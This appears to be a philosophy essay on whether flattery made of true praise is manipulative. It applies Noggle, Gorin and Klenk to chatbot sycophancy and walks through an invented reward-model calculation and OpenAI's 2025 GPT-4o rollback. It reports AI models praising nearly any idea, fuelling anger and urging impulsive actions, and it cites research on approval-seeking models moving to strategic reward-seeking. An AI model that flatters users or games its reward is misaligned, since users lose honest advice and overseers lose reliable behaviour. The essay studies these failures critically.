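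On Noggle's account, whether the writer has manipulated the owner depends on the writer's own opinions. He thinks the menu is good, so he isn't trying to give the owner a false belief or misplaced pride. He has also stated the faults, so he isn't using the compliment to distract from them. That leaves the owner's fondness for him. He has manipulated the owner if he thinks it would be foolish of the owner to choose an adviser for his compliments and is counting on that happening, but not if he thinks people who notice good work deserve some affection for it. He may well never have considered the question.

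On Gorin's account, we can ask whether the café writer would have given the compliment if it were false, and whether he would have given it if it won him nothing. Carlos would have praised Lucinda's work even if it were terrible. The café writer wouldn't praise a dull menu, so his compliment does track reasons as information about the menu. But he would have left it out if it weren't going to please the owner. As a way of making the owner fond of him, it doesn't track reasons, since any true remark with the same effect would have satisfied him just as well. This is the same type of manipulation as two months of sound advice from a man who wants your trust. That case may seem worse because it ends in a lie, and without the lie many people would have no complaint.

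Bare enthusiasm, such as "A café! Oh, wow", gives no reasons and makes no claims, so some definitions of manipulation would exclude it. Claudia Mills, for example, described the manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin objects that this definition leaves out manipulation that offers no reasons. Someone who keeps smoking in front of a person who is trying to quit, hoping for a relapse, hasn't offered a reason, but it seems natural to call that manipulation.

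Noggle's account can handle enthusiasm because it covers emotions as well as beliefs, and he includes tone of voice among the ways to create an impression without asserting anything. If the writer fakes excitement that he thinks a mediocre plan doesn't deserve, he is trying to make the owner feel something inappropriate, but he isn't if he really is excited about cafés. On Gorin's account, the enthusiasm is manipulative because the writer included it for its effect and would have done so for any plan. Sunstein would presumably not worry about the savings, because the reply goes straight on to the lease, but it is again unclear what his account implies about liking.

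The accounts differ most over announced flattery. The owner knows from the outset that the praise is indiscriminate, so the influence isn't hidden, and on Susser and colleagues' account it isn't manipulation. The department store leaflet, which seemed to work better after three days, casts some doubt on this. An owner could remember the warning and still not notice that old compliments were swaying their choice of adviser. One could call that a hidden influence, although the owner could probably work it out if they thought about it.

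Noggle says in a note that the victim's awareness of an influence makes no difference to whether it is manipulative. You can know that somebody is tempting you and still give in. Flattery that users have been told about might still work as a temptation, because one of Noggle's ideals is that people's strongest desires should match what they think they have most reason to do. If a user thinks a blunter chatbot would help them more but goes back to the flattering one anyway, their desire doesn't match their judgment. In a 2025 book, Noggle describes choosing against one's own better judgment as the mistake that manipulative pressure relies on. But a user might think that pleasant conversation is reason enough to go back, in which case they haven't made this mistake.

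For Gorin, flattery that a system warns users about is the clearest failure to track reasons, because the warning amounts to an admission that the system praises plans whether or not they are good. Openness is no more of a defence here than it was for the man who wanted his colleague to start drinking.

### Jokes, music and a friendly tone

The main objection to these accounts is that people influence each other by non-rational means all the time and mostly do nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shocking pictures of the effects of smoking, appeals to imagine yourself in another person's place, and dressing up for a date. Gorin's example is putting on upbeat music because you know it makes a friend tap their foot. A doctor may soften her voice with a frightened patient. If an account counts all of this as manipulation, then calling flattery manipulative is not much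 of a criticism.

Sunstein can reply that the word "sufficiently" in his definition excludes most of these cases. Choosing a song to dance to doesn't call for much deliberation, so music doesn't deprive anyone of it. The remaining cases don't trouble him much, because he regards some manipulation as play and speculates that people who object to every form of it lack a sense of humour. But we can't use his definition to judge whether a friendly tone is manipulative until we have decided how much reflection the situation demands, which is often the point in dispute.

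On the hidden-influence view, jokes and music aren't manipulative because they are out in the open. A soft voice wouldn't be manipulative either, even if the patient didn't notice it, as long as she easily could have or it exploited no weakness. This is a good reply, but it also rules out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss and which people ordinarily call manipulation.

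Whichever account of manipulation is right, a friendly tone can't be defended against the charge just because every reply must have some tone. Defenders of nudges have argued in a similar way that a surgeon must describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and so might as well choose the description that steers the patient well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man on his way to a job interview who uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a company has to give its chatbot some tone, but it doesn't follow that it may choose whichever one makes users most reluctant to leave.

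Noggle has the most convincing reply to the objection. He judges an influence by the direction in which the influencer means to move you. If a friend describes starving children in vivid detail because she thinks you are giving their suffering too little weight, she is using your emotions to correct your view. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". A therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment is doing the same. So a doctor isn't manipulating a patient when she softens her voice because he is more frightened than he needs to be, but a salesman is manipulating a customer when he uses the same voice to make her too comfortable to ask about the price.

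A drawback of this reply is that it implies sincere people never manipulate. Noggle accepts that an advertiser who believes in his product doesn't manipulate, and neither does a racist who stirs up fears he thinks are justified, although the racist deserves blame for other reasons. The obsequious flatterer whom Eylon and Heyd call the dog, who half believes his own compliments, would mostly not count as a manipulator either. It is also very hard to tell whether somebody has manipulated you. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, Noggle says, we need to know how much anger Smith thought appropriate, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. He concludes that we would do better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame and punishment.

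Gorin could say that innocent jokes and music do track reasons of a sort. That a joke is funny is a good reason to laugh at it, and someone who tells it for fun will drop it if it turns out not to be funny, whereas a salesman will drop it if it stops helping him sell, however funny it is. The interview suit is a harder case. You wouldn't wear it if it didn't impress anyone, and it is little evidence of whether you can do the job. Perhaps wearing it shows that you take the interview seriously, which is a real if minor reason to hire you. It is also unclear which reasons an influence has to track. The owner has reasons to protect their savings and, on a bad day, reasons to want some comfort, and praise given without regard to the first kind may serve the second well.

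### The account that fits flattery best

Gorin's account seems to fit flattery best. A flatterer chooses praise for its effect on the hearer, which is very nearly what Gorin means by an influence that fails to track reasons. The account separates true praise chosen for its effect from praise given because it is earned, without having to suppose that the person praised holds a false belief. It also covers praise that people see through, which the hidden-influence view mostly doesn't. Noggle's account handles innocent influence better, but it doesn't count flatterers as manipulative if they have never asked themselves whether they deserve the favour they want, which is probably true of most flatterers.

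A drawback of Gorin's account is that it counts a guest who praises the soup only to please the host as a manipulator. The wording of the draft also counts a doctor who gives excellent advice purely for the fee. His published definition may exclude the doctor, since the process by which she arrives at her advice still follows the patient's condition, but it still includes the guest.

One response is to accept this and stop treating "manipulation" as an accusation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen does this in a 2025 book, arguing that manipulation isn't even typically bad and that much of it smooths over awkwardness and helps people get along. Instead of a strict definition, he lists several features and holds that an influence is more manipulative the more of them it has. They include playing on a psychological vulnerability, lacking transparency, having effects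 the person doesn't want, and departing from what one would expect in the situation. By the last feature, praising the numbers when asked about a family's savings is more manipulative than praising the soup at dinner, where praise is expected. Anyone who accepts this view needs a separate explanation of why some flattery is wrong, because calling it manipulation no longer shows that it is.

Gorin's account also leaves out the wish for approval, which distinguishes flattery from a bribe or a scare. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness in the other person. Adding the weakness condition to Gorin's definition would make it more specific to flattery, and a lot of small talk would no longer count as manipulation. But wanting others to think well of us isn't obviously a weakness, since people who run a café, for example, would do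 it worse if they didn't care at all what anyone thought of the place.

The hardest part of Gorin's definition to apply to chatbots is the word "deliberately". Some philosophers define manipulation without it, but on Gorin's account somebody must have chosen the praise for its effect. When the flatterer is a chatbot rather than a person, it is unclear whether the program, the company that trained it, or nobody made that choice.

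## Whether a system without motives can flatter or manipulate

So far we have assumed that a person wrote the café replies, and our verdicts depended on what he wanted. A language model may not want anything. If it isn't trying to win anyone's favour, its compliments aren't flattery, even if they sound like it. The same objection applies to manipulation if manipulation requires an intention, as Noggle holds, or a deliberate choice, as Gorin holds.

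One response is to call the behaviour sycophancy, which AI researchers mostly define without reference to motives. But changing the word doesn't fully answer the objection. True praise chosen to please differed from earned praise only in that one writer wanted the owner to like him. If nobody wants anything, the two replies are the same, and it is hard to see how only one could be objectionable.

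### Sycophancy from people and from machines

Du and colleagues, who study communication, accept the objection's premise that AI systems lack "intentionality, social positioning, or conscious goals". They also compare human and AI sycophancy, and the table gives the main differences.

| | Between people | From a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Deliberate pursuit of personal or professional goals | Training data, training objectives and design choices |
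| Direction | Often mutual | From the system to the user |
| Audience | Often other people in the room | Usually nobody but the user |
| Initiative | May steer the conversation to create an opening for praise | Mostly waits for the user to express a view or feeling |
| Variation | Depends on the flatterer's personality, knowledge and position | The same tendencies across all users and topics |

Most of these differences don't support the objection. Flattery between people may not be as mutual as Du and colleagues suggest. In *Flattery*, Eylon and Heyd say it is typically one-way, because it depends on one person having higher status than the other. Bosses compliment their subordinates but don't normally flatter them. On this view, praise that goes only from chatbot to user is closer to typical flattery.

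A private compliment can still be flattery, though the lack of an audience may change how well it works, partly because no onlooker can show disbelief. Du and colleagues think that sycophancy from AI acts mainly on how users see themselves, since no group is present for it to influence.

That leaves the first row, on whether sycophancy is strategic or trained in. Du and colleagues define sycophancy between people as praise, support or agreement that serves the speaker's self-interest, but they define AI sycophancy without mentioning self-interest. By their definitions, AI sycophancy is not a kind of human sycophancy. This doesn't matter if we only need a name for a pattern of output, but it means we can't assume that whatever is wrong with human sycophancy is also wrong with AI sycophancy.

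### Flatterers who don't know their own motives

Some human flatterers don't have a plan either. Eylon and Heyd connect their "dog", the obsequious flatterer who only half understands his own motives, with Aristotle's description of someone who is excessively agreeable but has "no end in view". If people can flatter without knowing their own aims, perhaps a chatbot can flatter without having any.

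This doesn't follow, because the dog does have a motive. He wants attention and appreciation from somebody above him, and Eylon and Heyd explain his lack of insight partly by how badly he needs them. People can deceive themselves only about motives they have. Aristotle's terms also favour the objection, since he calls the person with no end in view obsequious and reserves the word "flatterer" for someone who seeks an advantage.

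Plato's account in the *Gorgias* is more helpful. As Eylon and Heyd describe it, flattery includes whole practices, such as oratory, cosmetics and pastry cooking. These practices aim at people's pleasure and not their good, rely on guesswork instead of knowledge, and are easy to confuse with genuine arts, as pastry cooking is with medicine. The pastry cook may not realise that anything is wrong with this, but his trade is still flattery because it aims at pleasure, whatever he personally wants from his customers.

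Eylon and Heyd set aside Plato's sense of flattery, a practice aimed at pleasure, because our notion is more personal. But Plato's sense suits a chatbot better than theirs does, since it doesn't require whatever produces the praise to want anything. Something must still direct the practice toward pleasure, and for a chatbot the obvious candidate is its training.

### How ratings select for praise

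Companies typically train a chatbot in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes starting from a model trained on large amounts of data and training it further on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and an update makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover questions such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

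Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, summarises a common way to score what people like. People rank a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those rankings, and the predictions serve as the reward.

Suppose that raters see two replies to the café's owner. Both set out the high rent and the missing reserve, and neither contains anything false. The warm reply also says that the menu is well thought out, which it is, and the plain reply doesn't mention the menu. Raters prefer the warm reply 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented, but the method is standard.)

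To turn this preference into scores, developers can use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

$$\Pr(\text{warm preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_p}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the reward for the warm reply, $r_p$ is the reward for the plain one, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... The formula implies that the odds that a rater prefers the warm reply are $e^{r_w - r_p}$. Those odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the gap between the rewards is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The odds depend only on this gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards would not change them.

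The next step uses the rewards to adjust the model. If training maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{5 r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $y$ is a possible reply and $r(y)$ is its reward. $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the model gives this reply before and after training. $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The 5 measures how strongly the training pushes toward higher rewards, and it would be larger if the penalty were smaller.

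If the original model gives each reply half the time, the odds of the warm reply after training are $e^{5 \times (r_w - r_p)} = 1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, which is a probability of 7.6/8.6, or about 88%. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 5, the warm reply would appear 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With a multiplier of 10, it would appear 98% of the time.

Nobody in this example said or rewarded anything false, and nobody needed to want the owner's favour. Raters slightly preferred a pleasant true remark, and training amplified that preference. Raters chose the plain reply two-fifths of the time, but users will now see it only about one time in eight.

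The example also shows why it is hard to say whether a particular compliment is flattery. About 88 of every 100 replies now praise the menu, but 50 would have done so without the training. If the owner gets one of the 88, nobody can tell whether it is one of the 38 that the training added.

The calculation does not depend on whether the praise is true. If the menu were dull and the raters liked the compliment just as much, the same gap of 0.41 would make the model praise the dull menu 88% of the time. To get only true praise, the developers would need another reward signal that penalises false praise heavily enough to outweigh the raters' liking for it. The same preference can therefore lead the model to choose true praise or to praise indiscriminately, depending on what else the training rewards.

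Researchers have also suggested using human feedback to reduce manipulation. People would label how manipulative each output is, and training would make the manipulative ones rarer. Klenk doubts that this would be reliable, since people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation. In the café example, each rater sees only an accurate and friendly reply, so there is no manipulation for them to spot.

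### What the developer wanted

The department store's leaflet could flatter people without having motives, because the store had the motive and used the leaflet as its instrument. Perhaps a chatbot is also an instrument, and the company that trained it is the flatterer.

This is a good answer if a company decides its chatbot should praise people to keep them as customers. It is less clear what to say if nobody decided that. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a useful case because the company published two accounts of how it happened.

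OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model had been praising virtually any idea a user had. OpenAI also listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the symptoms.

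OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

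The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal counts against the warm reply by 0.3, perhaps because raters looking for useful advice find the compliment distracting. The gap in favour of the warm reply shrinks from 0.41 to 0.11, and the model gives that reply about 63% of the time. If other changes halve the influence of the main signal, the gap grows to 0.26 and the model gives the warm reply about 78% of the time, even though nobody has made flattery a goal or rewarded it more than before.

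OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

It is difficult to find anyone at OpenAI who wanted the model to flatter people. The company's published rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI did want users to like the replies. It rewarded replies that they liked and relied on their approval when its own testers had doubts. A human flatterer wants to be liked and chooses praise for that purpose, whereas here the company wanted its model to be liked and the praise emerged from training.

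The company was explaining its own mistake and had an obvious interest in calling the flattery an accident. It also described its assessment as early and said only that the changes may have contributed. Its admission that it overrode its testers is more credible, because it reflects badly on the company.

### What the training selected for

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) considers how an AI system might manipulate people without its designers intending it to. It finds that a definition of such manipulation might depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

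- Incentive: whether a behaviour that influences people would increase the system's reward during training.
- Intent: whether the system goes through something we can understand as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective.
- Covertness: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: whether the influence leaves people worse off, for instance compared with what would have happened without it.

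The first of these is closest to what happened with GPT-4o. Carroll and colleagues warned that training on human feedback probably gives a system an incentive to obtain raters' approval by any available means, including manipulative ones. One of their examples was a confident tone, which might win approval for a wrong answer. But they considered an incentive neither sufficient for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it, nor necessary, since a system could in principle behave manipulatively by chance.

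They added intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives, and they stressed that the term implied nothing about a system's mind. One test they discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. GPT-4o passes in one sense, because training would have produced a blunter model if users had given a thumbs-up to blunt replies. But this adaptation happens in the training process. A finished model can compliment the café's owner without planning anything, just as a person can say "bless you" without hoping for a result.

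The division between the training and the model may not always be so clear. Ye and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained to seek approval in simple interactions can go on to more strategic ways of obtaining reward. Such a model might acquire something much more like a motive, and the objection's premise would no longer hold. OpenAI's account does not suggest that GPT-4o had reached that point, although in 2023 Carroll and colleagues described methods for measuring a language model's incentives and intent as still preliminary.

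Covertness and harm do less to explain flattery. Carroll and colleagues thought manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Flattery that works even after it has been announced doesn't fit either category very well. An owner who knows about the warning and drifts back to the chatbot hasn't quite assented to the influence, but nobody has forced them. As for harm, an owner who has heard about the rent and the reserve doesn't seem worse off for also hearing that the menu is good. When a machine selects true praise, the incentive is the only one of the four that is clearly present.

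Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already proposed a definition of manipulation that requires the person's response to benefit the system, without requiring intent. They say we can often judge what benefits a system from the objective its developers trained it on. The benefit requirement excludes accidental manipulation. It can also replace the "gain" in the usual definition of flattery, since a chatbot trained on ratings benefits when people approve of its replies.

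A reward explains why a chatbot praises people, even though it is arguably not a benefit to the chatbot, only a number that determines how the developers' software adjusts the model. Some orchids attract male bees because their flowers resemble females. An orchid has no motives, but its flowers have this shape because plants that attracted more bees left more offspring. Chatbot praise can be there to please people in the same sense. The praise then has a purpose even though nobody wishes for the owner's favour, which is enough for Plato's notion of flattery but not for the psychologists' definition.

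### Indifference to reasons

Manipulation may not require a wish of that kind. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, first defined it as "careless influence" in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021). In his account, manipulators aim to make people do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether the method reveals to those people any reasons they may have for it. Manipulators don't have to give bad reasons, hide anything or wish anyone harm. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the old word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan very carefully.

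This is close to Gorin's idea of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The 2021 version has the same difficulty with machines, because it requires somebody who aims at an effect. In 2024 Klenk argued that the goal could be functional. A recommender system that offers you another video has the function of keeping you watching, whatever its designers intended. If showing you reasons to watch isn't part of that function, the system is manipulative on his account.

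Klenk chose this version partly for cases in which nobody means to trick anyone. He mentions software that tests different web page designs on visitors and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The page's owner may only have wanted better sales, but the winning design may work by confusing people. Klenk says we may still call the owner's conduct manipulative, because the owner didn't care how the design achieved its effect.

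OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o was much like this, except that the company made the final choice itself. It tried a new model on some of its users, saw that they liked it and released it without knowing enough about why. In 2024, Klenk still regarded systems that optimise their output for its effect on users as a future possibility, but a model trained with a reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings is at least a simple version of one.

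Still, OpenAI was not wholly indifferent to reasons, because it also rewarded correct and helpful answers, and so reasons influenced what the model wrote. Klenk's 2021 view that an action either is or isn't manipulative is hard to apply to a system with many rewards. It seems more accurate to say that the new signal made the model's replies depend less on reasons and more on approval.

Klenk acknowledges a more serious problem with his account, which is that it might make everything generative AI produces manipulative. In 2021 he suggested that most AI systems can't grasp even cause and effect, let alone what it is for something to be a reason, and that this might in principle prevent them from influencing people without manipulating them. AI capabilities have changed a great deal since then, but the worry doesn't depend only on them. If no chatbot can aim to reveal reasons, then deserved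 praise from a chatbot is as manipulative as false praise, and the charge of manipulation isn't specific to flattery.

One way to avoid this is to apply the question to particular rewards instead of the whole system. Suppose a reward for correct answers makes a chatbot point out the high rent. The remark appears because the rent is high, and it shows the owner a reason to be careful. If raters favoured a compliment for being pleasant, it appears because it was pleasant, even if it is also true. On this reading, true praise chosen because it pleases differs from earned praise even when a program writes both, because different parts of the training explain them. Bare enthusiasm is manipulative in the same way if it became common because people enjoyed it.

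We could not detect this difference by reading the replies. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating any discrepancy as a sign of indifference. When the praise is true but selected, there might be no discrepancy, since a good adviser would probably also mention a good menu. A better test would be to retrain the model without the approval signal and see whether compliments become rarer. Few people outside the companies could do this, and it would show only how often the signal adds a compliment.

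The GPT-4o case partly supports the idea that the aim was the developer's, but only the aim of being liked. It fits much better with the idea that the praise was there because training selected for it. If OpenAI's explanation is right, we can understand the flattery without supposing that the model wanted anything or that any employee wanted it to flatter. Klenk's account explains why this might still be manipulation. But the psychologists' definition of flattery requires somebody who wants to be liked, and the only candidate is the company. It is reasonable to say that GPT-4o was manipulative even though it didn't flatter its users in the sense that a courtier flatters a king.

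OpenAI's first statement promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This still rewards approval, so on Klenk's account it doesn't remove the indifference. It may reduce the indifference, because people's later opinions of advice depend more on whether it was good than their first reactions do. For example, an owner who has lost their savings on a café is unlikely to still approve of the compliment.

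## What is wrong with flattery that leaves no false belief

Calling a compliment manipulative doesn't show that it wrongs anyone. Few hosts would want an apology from a guest who praised the soup only to please them, even if Gorin is right that the guest manipulated them. If a chatbot's compliments are wrong and the guest's are not, manipulation can't explain the difference.

True praise chosen to flatter is the best test case because there is so little in it to criticise. The café's owner hears about both faults, and everything they hear is true. One could still object that the writer has failed to respect the owner's judgment, has given them an imitation of esteem, or would make them worse at judging themselves if this went on for months.

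### Respect for the owner's judgment

The argument from respect goes like this:

1. People can weigh reasons and decide for themselves, and others owe it to them to influence them through that ability.
2. A flatterer influences people through their wish for approval, without giving them a reason that bears on what they feel or do.
3. So a flatterer withholds something he owes, even if his praise is true and the other person knows what he is up to.

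In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) explain the idea behind the first premise with an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you can tell him to move without arguing that the world would contain less pain if he did, or hoping that he is fond of you. He respects you by moving and, usually, by apologising. Your demand works through his free and rational will, since only somebody who understands it as a claim can act on it. If his apology is insincere, he is only trying to placate you, and he is managing you when he should be answering you, as a flatterer does more pleasantly.

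In support of the second premise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Suppose the owner, who can still go to any adviser, returns to this one instead of a blunter one because of the compliment. On Massimo Renzo's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, manipulators try to make us fall short, either by not doing what we have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. If the flattering adviser is also the more competent one, the owner has made a good choice for the wrong reason, which could still be a fault.

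The first premise is too strong, because it would also forbid jokes and a doctor's gentle voice. A defender could narrow it to cases where someone has asked for help with a decision. The helper then owes them reasons that bear on that decision. This narrower premise is plausible, and it explains what is wrong with telling the owner that bad numbers are solid. But the writer who selected true praise has done what this premise requires. The owner asked about their savings, and he told them about the rent and the reserve. They didn't ask whether to like him, and people rarely decide that by weighing reasons.

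Another objection is that users ask for flattery and enjoy it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT 5 and withdrew the previous model. Eisikovits and Turner recount in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* that many subscribers complained that they missed the old model's warm and enthusiastically agreeable tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had botched the change, and OpenAI gave them the old model back. It seems odd to say that OpenAI disrespected these users by giving them what they had campaigned for.

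One reply is that flattery produced the attachment, so the attachment can't justify the flattery. In TIME, the anthropologist Webb Keane calls chatbot sycophancy a new version of a "dark pattern", an interface that a company designs to work against its users, and compares it to infinite scrolling. Cheng and colleagues point out that people's preference for sycophantic responses also gives developers a reason to keep producing them. But people also become attached to good teachers, and we don't ignore what they say about those teachers because they are attached, so the reply relies on the assumption that attachment to a chatbot is bad.

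A better question is what users have agreed to. Someone who tells a chatbot "Be encouraging, I'm having an awful month" has decided how they want it to talk to them, so the encouragement works through their own judgment. The owner who asked about their savings made no such decision. A user who clicks on a thumbs-up approves of one reply and probably isn't asking for more compliments from then on. So the objection holds for flattery that people knowingly request, which may include some of what those subscribers wanted back, but not for the flattery that everyone else gets by default.

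One could also object that flattery doesn't reduce anyone's autonomy. The owner had the facts, the wish for approval was their own, and they chose the adviser they liked. In an abstract that Soziopolis reprints, Sophie Gibert argues that the wrong in wrongful manipulation has to do with our rights against interference by others, which she says are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. If she is right, a flatterer could wrong the owner without making the owner's choice less autonomous.

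However, this makes it harder to object to true praise chosen to flatter. Concealing the rent clearly interferes with the owner's decision, but it is much less clear what a true remark about the menu interferes with if the owner also has all the other facts.

Greenspan suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in small-scale relationships between people, though it still sets important limits on them. That seems right for the guest who praises the soup. But a company that trains a chatbot to praise its users doesn't have a small-scale relationship with any of them, even if the chatbot makes it sound that way. The company may therefore be more at fault than the guest.

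The argument from respect could also be about the flatterer's attitude. The English writer Mary Astell, whose remarks on flattery date from 1694 to 1700, thought that flattery was an insult. According to Blank, she took it to mean "I have a very mean Opinion both of your Understanding and Vertue". That fits a flatterer who tells the owner that bad numbers are solid and expects to be believed. It is unfair to a writer who trusted the owner with the bad news. At worst, he thought the owner needed a compliment to make the news easier to take, as a doctor might give a child a sticker after an injection. Some adults would find that condescending and others would appreciate it.

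### An imitation of esteem and friendship

Plato complains in the *Gorgias* that flattery aims at people's pleasure and not their good. In the translation that *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* quotes, flattery "cares not one jot for what is best". Socrates says that gymnastics and medicine look after the body, and legislation and justice look after the soul. Flattery imitates each of these, putting cosmetics in place of gymnastics, pastry cooking in place of medicine, sophistry in place of legislation and oratory in place of justice. Socrates adds that if a pastry cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children over which of them understood food, the doctor would starve.

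A company that trains its chatbot on ratings is running a similar contest, with adults as the jury. But in our example, both replies to the owner listed the rent and the missing reserve, so the raters were choosing between the same warnings with and without flattery. Plato objects here to pastry cooks who pass themselves off as doctors, and that objection doesn't apply to flattery added to real advice.

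Flattery could still displace good advice later. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* emphasises that for Plato the same activity, such as rhetoric, can be both an art and the flattering imitation of it, and describes a gradual movement from one toward the other. Advice could change in the same way if each round of training moved the faults a little further down the reply, until few people read that far. This would be a reason to monitor a chatbot that gives selective but true praise, though the owner who reads about the rent today has lost nothing.

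In *Flattery*, Eylon and Heyd start from Plato but focus on other goods, namely friendship and the esteem of people whose opinion is worth having. They begin from the premise that it is reasonable to want these things. An honest compliment from a competent judge ought to please us, so they call our weakness for flattery "the vice of a virtue". The trusting and the lonely are among the people most vulnerable to it, as well as the vain.

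They also claim that flattery provides the pleasure that normally comes with these goods without the goods themselves, and that both the compliment and the relationship it seems to express are fake.

Finally, Eylon and Heyd claim that we often can't tell flattery from honest praise. A crafty flatterer who doesn't exaggerate may be impossible to detect. The only people safe from him are too suspicious to believe anybody, so they lose honest compliments too. Flattery therefore takes the place of honest praise. They conclude that flattery does an unusual kind of damage because it corrupts another person's character, while ordinary deception harms its victim's interests and most vices corrupt the person who has them.

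But this corruption seems to depend on a mistake. Eylon and Heyd say that flattery traps people in self-delusion when they innocently trust the flatterer's friendship. Someone who trusts a friendship that doesn't exist has a false belief, and this section is about flattery that leaves none.

Eylon and Heyd's discussion of King Lear suggests how flattery might harm someone who isn't mistaken about it. Lear invites his daughters to say how much they love him and rewards the two who flatter him. Eylon and Heyd say that he should have known better, and perhaps did. Someone might know that the affection is an imitation and settle for it because it is easier to get. In the same way, a person might buy plastic plants and give up gardening without ever believing that the plastic ones were alive. They have lost something, since they now have no real plants, but the shop hasn't wronged them.

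For some users, a better comparison would be a shop that sold plastic food to the hungry. Lonely people need company more than most people need plants, and a business that offers them an imitation because they keep coming back for it is taking advantage of that need. This is a serious complaint even if the users believe nothing false. But it is a complaint about whom the business sells to and what it knows about them, and the café's owner, who wanted advice about a lease, may not be lonely.

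It is also unclear how often the imitation replaces the real thing. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small difference in social satisfaction after three weeks, which is only weak evidence that it does.

Turner and Eisikovits apply Aristotle to chatbots. Aristotle distinguishes a friend, who aims at what is best for you, from a flatterer, who aims only at what is pleasant. In an announcement for Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, Turner describes AI sycophancy as an Aristotelian vice that harms both individuals and liberal-democratic institutions. He says it can be either obsequiousness or flattery, which Aristotle treats as separate vices. He also says that sycophancy rules out true Aristotelian friendship with AI.

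The conclusion about friendship is probably true, but sycophancy may not be the reason. In Aristotle's best kind of friendship, each person wishes the other well for the other's own sake. If a chatbot has no wishes, as Du and colleagues assume, it can't be that kind of friend even if it isn't sycophantic.

Sycophancy does prevent something friends are useful for, which is correcting our faults. Blank quotes Astell's view that true friends "endeavour to please in order to serve". They mainly try to correct the fault you are fondest of, which a flatterer always soothes. We can test whether a program does the same without asking what it wants. Models that endorsed people whom a forum had judged to be in the wrong fail this test badly. The selected true praise passes, since the writer went straight to the rent and the reserve. Astell's test allows even the pleasing part if it serves the owner,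 for example by keeping them reading.

Even where flattery takes the place of esteem or friendship, that may not make it very bad. Eylon and Heyd report that Thomas Aquinas thought flattery was usually a slight sin rather than a mortal one, since it tends to come from a mere craving to please or from need. He made exceptions for flattery that encourages sin, aims to injure someone, or creates an occasion for sin even by accident. He thought quarrelling was a more serious sin, though flattery was more shameful.

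Eylon and Heyd doubt the comparison between flattery and quarrelling. They say that people quarrel on equal terms and can stay friends, whereas flattery replaces friendship with a fake. But Aquinas's exceptions are still helpful for judging chatbots. OpenAI said that its withdrawn model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so some of its replies would have counted as serious cases even if no one meant harm. A true remark about a menu would be a slight one.

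### Self-knowledge and independent judgment

These arguments are about compliments taken one at a time. A compliment that does no harm once might do harm if the owner gets one every day.

1. To live well, people need a fair idea of what they are good and bad at. They also need to be able to judge their own work without waiting for somebody else's verdict.
2. They learn both things partly from how other people respond to them.
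3. Someone who chooses his responses to please them gives them a lopsided record to learn from and makes them used to praise.
4. So flattery can, over time, leave people with less self-knowledge and less independence, even if every compliment was true.

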